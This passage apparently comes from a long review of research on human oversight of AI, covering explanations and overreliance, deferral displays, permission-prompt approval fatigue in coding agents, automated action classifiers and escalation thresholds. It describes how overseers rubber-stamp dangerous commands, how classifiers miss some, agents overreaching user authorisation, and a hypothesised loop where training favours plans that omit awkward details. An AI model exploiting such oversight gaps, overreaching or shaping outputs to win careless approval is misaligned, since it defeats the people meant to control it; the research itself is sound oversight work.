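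*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people reject wrong advice, which participants rejected 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, which made them accept more of both the right and the wrong advice.

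People reached the right answer more often with explanations because they accepted more advice, and most of it was right. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the one that had both explanations and separate verdicts, still below the 75% that people would have reached by accepting everything. With the plainest display, they accepted 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of wrong advice. With the full display, they accepted 77.4% and 64.6%. An approval had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in both cases, so it remained almost useless as evidence that the AI was right.

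The main experiment by Warren and colleagues measured checking by recording which documents 208 participants opened. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw one of two kinds of explanation. But participants accepted wrong predictions 36% of the time without an explanation and 39% and 32% of the time with one, which wasn't a significant difference. This may be because the explanations summarised the documents and some participants could spot faulty reasoning in them. However, half of the predictions were wrong, and the evidence was always one click away.

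*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model led to the highest agreement with correct answers and the highest rate of recovery from wrong ones. On another task, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. A used car's fair price, by contrast, isn't in the advertisement, so a buyer may have no way to test a persuasive explanation.

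Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, avoided the two main weaknesses of these designs by using an AI's real mistakes and including people who worked without it. Their raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI fact-checker was unsure about 280 of these sentences and right on only 60.5% of them. On the sentences it got right, people working alone were correct 71.3% of the time, while people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were correct about 85% of the time. On the sentences it got wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdicts made people significantly less accurate than those working alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

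On the sentences the AI got wrong, showing the verdict alone did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but showing it with the reasoning or a confidence score did. This suggests the reasoning made wrong verdicts more persuasive, although accuracy was also somewhat lower with the verdict alone. Showing only search results and quoted passages raised accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences the AI got right and left it about the same on those it got wrong, at 64.0% compared with 61.5%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's two best answers also helped when its first choice was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

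These benefits may not last as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters who had become better at the task. The quoted evidence no longer helped these raters, and the display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

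## Showing or hiding the AI's answer on the cases it defers

If a recommendation sways the overseer's judgement and makes her check less, an AI could withhold it when unsure. The closest tests of this idea come from selective prediction, in which an AI answers some cases itself and defers the rest to a human. On a deferred case, the designer can show the human the AI's answer, a message that the AI has deferred, both or neither.

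In 1970, Chow analysed classifiers that may decline to answer when they are uncertain. But low confidence is a crude reason to defer, because people may find the same cases just as hard. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes a refinement called learning to defer, in which the system also learns from people's past answers and hands over the cases that people are likely to answer better. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) is about systems that also learn when to show the AI's answer, which is a separate choice from when to defer.

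### Finding animals in camera-trap images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, worked with photographs from the Serengeti, taken by cameras that fire when something moves nearby. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI gave each image a score m between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and deferred when

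θ₁ ≤ m ≤ θ₂.

If the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the AI would send an image scoring 0.5 to a person and would label an image scoring 0.9 as "animal" by itself. Bondi and colleagues searched for the thresholds that made the AI and the human most accurate together while keeping deferrals rare.

The researchers chose to defer about 1% of images, which would cut the human work from roughly 300 hours a month to three. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and on 57.7% of those it deferred.

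Bondi and colleagues predicted how well the combined system would do using labels from volunteers who had worked without any AI. This assumes that people label a deferred image the same way they would without the AI. To test this, they had 198 people each label 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four displays. One display showed that the AI had deferred, another showed the AI's prediction, a third showed both, and the last showed neither. The participants did not know that the AI had deferred on all 80 images.

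| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% correct | about 57% |
| Deferral message | 61.9% correct | about 59% |

(The right-hand column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over both rows. The deferral message raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, averaged over both columns. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

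A rational viewer gives less weight to an AI's answer once she knows the AI was unsure of it. But the deferral message also helped people who saw no answer, so this can't be the whole explanation. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers didn't record how long people looked, so this is a guess.

By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 196 people, found that people performed better when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. They also felt more capable of the task, and Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to that. Which cases a person receives may therefore affect their performance more than the message that comes with them.

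### Why the wrong predictions did more damage

The harm from showing the prediction came from images that the AI got wrong. On these, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points below the roughly 51% for people who saw no message. On images that the AI got right, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, from about 66% to 71%.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people seemed especially drawn to wrong answers because the AI and the humans tended to find the same images hard. When the AI was right, about two thirds of people would have agreed with it anyway, so its prediction could change the minds of only the remaining third. When it was wrong, only about half would have agreed anyway, so its prediction could mislead the other half.

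The results fit the earlier model well, which assumes that people who would have disagreed with the AI adopt its answer at a fixed rate, the automatic approval rate α. On images the AI got right, showing its prediction changed 5.1 of a possible 34 points, so α was about 0.15. On images it got wrong, the change was 8.7 of a possible 51 points, so α was about 0.17. People followed the AI about as readily in both cases, but its wrong predictions could do more harm because more people would otherwise have disagreed with them.

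As before, with p for the AI's accuracy and q for the person's own, accuracy with the prediction on screen is

αp + (1−α)q = q + α(p − q).

If people can't tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones, showing them the prediction helps when the AI is more accurate than they are on the deferred cases and hurts when it is less accurate. A well-designed deferral rule sends people the cases on which they should do better than the AI. The better the rule works, the further the AI's accuracy on those cases falls below theirs, and the stronger the reason to hide its answers.

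The gap between p and q was partly artificial in this experiment, because Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. At that rate, and with the same effects, showing the prediction would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. At 63%, it would not have lowered accuracy at all.

The viewers also had good reason to trust the AI, which was right on nine of the ten images they had practised on with its help. A viewer who expects 90% accuracy and gets 50% will follow too many wrong predictions even if she reasons perfectly. The fall to 41.9% occurred only when viewers saw a prediction without being told that the AI had deferred. In the other three displays, including the one with both messages, they were right on about half of the images that the AI had got wrong.

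People only matched chance on these images, which is discouraging in another way. Among people who saw no prediction, the deferral message raised accuracy overall, but apparently not on the images the AI had got wrong, so most of the benefit must have come from images on which the AI didn't need help.

Showing the prediction also made people's answers less informative about whether the AI was right. Without any message, people agreed with the AI on about 66% of the images it got right and 49% of those it got wrong, so agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1.3. With the prediction on screen, the figures were 71% and 58%, and the ratio was 1.2. If we treat all viewers and images alike, the average answer carried 0.021 bits of information without the prediction and 0.014 with it, a third less. Both amounts are tiny because the images were so hard.

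Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern will appear with other datasets, other kinds of AI assistance or more expert users. They gave the test to two people who work with the Serengeti images professionally. Both did better with the deferral message, but the combinations of messages affected them somewhat differently.

### When showing the answer made no difference

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found no such harm. Participants judged whether statements were true or false and could search the web for evidence. In two of the study's designs, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. People who saw the AI's estimate for the statements left to them were about as accurate as people who didn't.

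One likely reason is the form of the answer. People in the camera-trap experiment read a flat verdict such as "no animal present", even when the AI's score was close to the middle, while the fact-checkers saw a probability. A 52% chance that a statement is true gives people almost nothing to follow. The fact-checkers' errors were also less like the AI's. The correlation between human and AI estimates was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

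People had the opposite problem with statements the AI was sure about. They gave its estimates too little weight and did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. The estimates still made people significantly more accurate when they had to judge every statement, so it would be a mistake to hide all of an AI's answers to protect people from the uncertain ones.

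The evidence from other tasks is mixed. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. The raters in the Gemini fact-checking study did better than the formula above predicts. The AI was less accurate than people working alone on the sentences it was unsure about (60.5% against about 67%), but showing raters its verdicts and reasoning left their overall accuracy about the same. They must have followed the AI more readily when it was right than when it was wrong.

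Whether to show or hide the AI's answer matters less as the AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran their experiment with GPT-4o, then estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design would still give people some statements, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On tasks like this one, there will soon need to be a reason other than accuracy to ask a human.

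### Clinicians who see only some of the predictions

In the camera-trap experiment, the viewer saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a display that hid part of the answer (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). They asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three or none.

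The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For each possible cause, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant it predicted that the patient had that condition. One group of clinicians saw every score. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead.

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to pick which scores to hide, so the AI was right on only about 10% of them. No real system could choose so well, which makes this close to a best case for hiding answers. The results for those predictions were:

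| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments (share of conditions present) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments (share of conditions absent) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing the wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy. Hiding them recovered part of the loss, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. Unneeded treatments returned to almost exactly the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed about 11 points above it. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake for these patients.

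Missed treatments were about as common when the predictions were hidden (42%) as when they were shown (41%). The rate with hidden predictions was higher only in comparison with no AI, and that comparison is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see the wrong predictions, but everyone treated the patients without AI first, so practice, tiredness or impatience could account for some of the difference.

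Hiding wrong predictions also looked better when judged by the clinicians' diagnoses than by their treatments. Diagnostic accuracy, the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions shown and 62% with them hidden. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with the predictions hidden, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. So hiding wrong predictions clearly did more good than harm in this experiment, though there is moderate evidence that it left clinicians too reluctant to treat.

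The clinicians still benefited from the predictions they did see. On those cases, the AI was right 91% of the time, and treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw only some.

### How people read a withheld answer

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians treated less when the AI declined to answer because some of them read the missing prediction as a "no". To continue, the clinicians had to pass a check by ticking a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Agreeing with this statement once may not have stopped them from taking a missing prediction as reassurance a few minutes later.

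Another possibility is that the visible predictions drew doctors' attention away from the hidden one. If the AI gives heart failure a score of 90 and defers on pneumonia, the doctor may decide that heart failure explains why the patient can't breathe and look no further. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to think something more likely because it comes to mind easily.

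Prior experience may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI deferred, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

Silence can be real evidence, so it isn't always a mistake to read something into it. When an AI withholds its prediction, the odds that the patient has the condition should change by the factor

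P(AI withholds, if the condition is present) / P(AI withholds, if it is absent).

Suppose 40% of patients have pneumonia, and the AI withholds its prediction for 10% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. A withheld prediction then halves the odds of pneumonia, and the probability falls from 40% to 25%. A doctor who treats fewer of the patients without a prediction is reasoning correctly. If the AI withholds equally often in both groups, the odds don't change and she should ignore the missing prediction.

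In practice, the factor can easily have the opposite effect. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a rare condition made up about 3% of the training examples. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the patients with the rare condition. If 3% of new patients also have it, a deferral should raise a doctor's estimate from 3% to between 12% and 16%, but a doctor who took the lack of an answer from the AI as a "no" would lower it.

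Doctors faced a similar problem with older software for reading mammograms, which marked areas that looked suspicious. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, says that radiologists must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked. Doing so would be the same error of omission that students made in the flight simulator. An explicit deferral message ought to be safer than an unmarked image because it tells the doctor that the AI hasn't cleared the patient, but the missed treatments suggest that doctors don't always understand this.

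Withholding AI advice on one question can also affect how people take the AI's advice on later questions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group got AI advice on all eight. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle questions, and had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two questions.

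Among the 30% of people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of that final advice was 38.2% with the constant adviser and 53.3% with the selective one. Among everyone else it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers chose at random which questions the selective AI would give no advice on, and the advice was always sound, so better advice can't explain the higher acceptance. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people found constant advice tiring to evaluate. It may also have annoyed them, because on two of the middle questions two options were equally good, and the constant adviser always recommended one the person hadn't chosen.

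Financial advisers might welcome this result, but it has a drawback for anyone who wants independent answers. When an AI withholds its answer because it is unsure, people answer that question more independently. The next time it gives an answer, though, its most confident users may answer less independently.

### Which cases reach the human

Even if a system hides all its answers, it still determines which cases the human sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether this selection affects people's judgement. They told 226 people that an AI had deferred on 150 images of galaxies, and asked them to sort the images into smooth galaxies and ones with visible structure, such as spiral arms. Nobody saw a prediction. Half of the galaxies were smooth for one group, and either 90% or 10% were smooth for the others.

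Such lopsided sets are realistic. When Pesenti and colleagues made one kind of galaxy rare in an AI's training data, about 90% of the images deferred under two of the three deferral methods showed that kind of galaxy.

People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was common. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the balanced group and 62% in the group where most galaxies were smooth. Accuracy on the other kind fell from about 78% to about 65% when that kind was common. This is the reverse of what happens in airport security, where screeners tend to miss rare dangerous objects.

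The participants seem to have expected a more even mix than they saw. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they called only about 57% smooth, compared with 47% when the true share was half. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who doubt a correct answer because they have already ticked "B" several times in a row. In the two lopsided groups, people who switched after a long run of identical answers were more likely to be wrong. This part of the analysis was exploratory. The experiment also had no group that saw a lopsided set without hearing about an AI, so the effect may have little to do with deferral.

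Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may not be evenly split between the possible answers. This would probably improve accuracy, but it would also give people some of the AI's information. An overseer who knows that 90% of the deferred galaxies are smooth will lean towards "smooth", and her answer will partly reflect that figure, not just the image in front of her.

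### From images to agents' questions

On cases where the AI does little better than a coin toss, these experiments support saying that the AI is unsure and leaving out its answer. Doing so helped in two of the experiments and made no detectable difference in the third.

An agent's overseer usually knows that the agent has deferred, because she receives the escalation. The closer comparison for her is therefore the much smaller drop from 61.9% to about 59%, rather than the fall to 41.9%, which comes from people who didn't know the AI had deferred. But an agent may also escalate because a rule forbids it to act alone, even when it is almost certain of the answer. If it doesn't give its reason, the overseer can't tell whether the question is hard or a formality.

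Agents also do better than chance on many of the questions they escalate. The coding agent in the running example asks whenever it is less than 90% sure, so it may be right 80% of the time on a question that the developer would get right 70% of the time on her own. With an α of one in six, showing her its recommendation raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to about 72%. The camera-trap result therefore holds for the accuracy of decisions only where the human is the better judge, but showing the recommendation makes the human's answer less informative in either case.

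Hiding the answer also makes more work for the person when an agent asks. Someone judging a photograph has everything she needs in front of her, but a developer who sees neither migration would have to work out the options herself. The agent can avoid this by describing both migrations without recommending either. It can't do the same with a permission request, which always reveals its preference.

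An unmarked question can also mislead her. Suppose the agent asks three questions about the shop and marks a recommended answer to the first two. It leaves the third, about how much downtime her customers would tolerate, unmarked because it can't infer her preference. Her own knowledge matters most on that question, but she may assume that either answer will do unless the agent explains why it made no recommendation.

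## What happens when people approve agents' actions all day

A coding agent can ask a developer for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Proposing an action also recommends it, so each request pulls her toward approving. The share of requests she approves without forming a judgement, α, can then rise because she gets tired and clicks out of habit, or because she learns that the agent's requests are usually fine.

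Learning alone can lead her to stop checking quickly. Suppose she starts with no idea how often the requests are bad. After n checked requests without a problem, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one is bad. As in the mammogram example, if missing a problem is 10 times as bad as having to do a check, checking is worthwhile only while that chance is above 12.5%, so she should stop after six clean requests. If missing a problem is 1,000 times as bad, because the agent could wipe the shop's database, she should keep checking for about 800. A developer who treats all requests alike will stop much too early for the few dangerous ones, and will then learn nothing more about how often requests are bad.

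### Claude Code's permission prompts

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and used "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

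Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan recommends a course of action just as a permission prompt does, so a recommendation alone can't explain the 97% approval rate. Plans presumably come up less often and depend more on the user's preferences, and some users may reject a plan because they want it revised.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, analysed 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

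Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to see what users would do with a bad request, which approval rates don't show. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

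The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. They blocked only six of the 116 commands (5%) that it let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked. The commands it missed may have looked less dangerous to everyone, but independent human judgement mattered most for those.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify a product change. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would run in "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most permission prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

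The software developer and writer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the automated checkers in three coding products missed most actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

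Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the tester study, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### What one approval is worth

The Claude Code figures give a rough likelihood ratio for each answer. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval has a ratio of 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12, in favour of "safe". A rejection has a ratio of 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5, in favour of "dangerous". If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approval lowers the risk to about one in 1,120, and a rejection raises it to about one in 220. In the earlier model, these rates correspond to an α of about 83%.

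However, the 97% comes from real users answering real prompts, a few of which were presumably dangerous, while the 86.4% comes from paid testers. We don't know how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 10% of them, the ratio for a rejection would be only 1.4, and if they rejected 1%, it would be 13.6. The ratio for an approval is much more certain, because it could not have exceeded 1/0.864, or 1.16, even if the testers had approved every safe command. After 50 prompts, that maximum falls to about 1.05.

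Two smaller experiments measured both rates in the same people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and those who saw richer screens did better. The other experiment, by Yan, appears in more detail below.

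| | Requests per person | Acceptable actions approved | Bad actions approved | Ratio of an approval | Ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users and Anthropic's testers | varied, some over 50 | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 10 |

People's approvals carried more information in the two short experiments, where bad requests were also far more common. We would expect this if long sessions and rare problems both make people check less, but the tasks differed in too many ways for the table to prove it. For example, in two thirds of the unsafe requests that Hossain and colleagues used, the problem lay in an earlier step, such as copying private data into a harmless-looking file. The conventional prompt didn't show that step, so even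 an attentive volunteer could have approved the request.

### Tired or trusting?

Perfectly careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% deserved approval, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But that can't explain why 86% of testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

Fatigue doesn't fully explain the testers' approvals either. About 83% approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or they may not have cared about somebody else's test environment. The share who didn't approve it later fell from 17% to 5%, which looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

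Evidence from real code review is similarly ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient overall.

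The drop in comments is weak evidence for habituation over justified trust. Yu and colleagues think it favours habituation, because a reviewer who has learned to trust the agents should approve more but inspect as closely as before. But reviewers have less to say about code they approve, and better code needs fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of their reviews outright, far below the 97% for permission prompts.

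Some developers report that they have become less careful. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 33.6% of practitioners said they paid less attention to permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters most for "approve and remember" buttons.

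Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, and the difference between them and other developers could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents did ask for approval. These results are self-reported, and people may not notice how little they check.

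A laboratory study suggests that people's attention can fade after an agent completes a single task correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes made a visible mistake and sometimes a hidden one. People caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when they had just seen a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and people caught about 40% of hidden mistakes whether or not they had seen a visible one earlier in the round. In 79% of the cases with a missed mistake, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

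There is decent evidence for fatigue, but people also seem to approve routine requests without much thought from the start. In either case, an approval is uninformative to the agent if the developer didn't read the request. The cause does matter to a designer, because fewer prompts should help a tired overseer, but one who reasonably expects commands to be safe will check more only if she can see that the remaining prompts are riskier.

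### When a filter or a rule decides what to ask

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to decide which requests reach the human. In this preregistered experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

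The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

When prompted about an overreaching action, people approved it 40.3% of the time in the first group, 46.1% in the second and 66.8% in the third. The third group saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about, so anyone who had firmly ruled out an action never had the chance to deny it in a prompt. The third group's higher rate therefore doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory and draws no causal conclusion.

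The preregistered comparison covers all overreaching actions, whether or not they triggered a prompt. People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of them than people who approved each action. They mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked.

Not all these approvals were mistakes. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce their trip in public. Some people, though, approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, someone in the third group was asked to approve the kind of action they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have reconsidered, or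 the request itself may have swayed them.

The second group is the most useful test of whether fewer prompts lead to more careful answers. They received 10 requests instead of 18, and the instructions told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved slightly more overreach than people who had to answer every request. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full working day, but it suggests that a good filter alone won't make people careful.

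### Can asking more make an agent less safe?

If every request uses up some attention, an agent that asks about everything may leave its overseer too tired to notice the request that matters. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) calculated what balance between asking and acting alone might be best. An AI model scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult cases. In a simulation, the agent then escalated every action above a given risk score and ran the others without asking.

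Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. After C requests, each further request lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. For request number ℓ, that chance is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

| Requests before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
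|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety is highest when the AI escalates fewer than all actions. But that peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. The paper's measurements cover the AI's risk scores and how far different reviewers agree on what is risky. Three versions of an AI model, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If human reviewers differ as much, some approvals that look careless may only reflect a greater tolerance for risk.

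Anthropic's tester figures allow a rough check with less favorable numbers. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and its overseer catches 17% of dangerous ones in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the agent asks about everything, she catches 11% on average. If it asks only about the 40 riskiest actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, she catches 15%. If it picks 40 actions at random, she catches only 7%. In this example, asking less is safer only if the filter that picks the 40 actions includes at least 65% of the dangerous ones. In all three cases she misses most of the dangerous actions, so the filter would also have to block some itself.

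### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond fatigue. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at the work itself and loses track of the details, so they are least able to step in when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

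Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If they count a tired person's approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out awkward details. These make careful review harder. If the testers' answers had been used as training data, they would have labelled 86% of the dangerous commands as acceptable.

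One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on approvals can't fix the problem if the approvals are poor.

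The reply about adaptation is reasonable, but the long-term claim goes further than the evidence. Much of the research on lost skills concerns other technologies or other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger. Some proposed remedies address fatigue directly, such as asking only about actions that need human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and giving overseers breaks or rotating them. Claude Code's users push back on whole plans far more often than on single commands, which is consistent with the idea of grouping actions.

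### The missing experiment on the label

None of these studies isolates the effect of a "(Recommended)" label. Permission prompts propose one action, and the researchers never compared the same option with and without the label. Yan deliberately described each action without recommending approval, and people still approved 40% or more of the overreach they saw.

Codex isn't the only agent that labels an option as recommended. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a tool called AskUserQuestion, which is also the name of Claude Code's question tool. If the model recommends an option, the instructions tell it to list that option first and add "(Recommended)" to its name. This changes both the option's position and its label, and people may favour the first option in a list however it is labelled.

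No published experiment appears to randomise the "recommended" label in agents' questions. Such an experiment would have to vary the label separately from the order of the options, and sometimes put the label on the worse option. It would also have to run long enough to show whether people read the hundredth labelled question differently from the tenth.

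## Asking for the human's answer first

An agent can keep its recommendation and still get an answer that the recommendation hasn't influenced, if it asks for the developer's view before showing its own. For the address migration, this would take six steps:

1. The agent settles on its recommendation, A at 80%, and the system stores it.
2. The agent shows her both migrations in random order with neither marked, along with the evidence, such as the size of the customer table and the files that read the address field.
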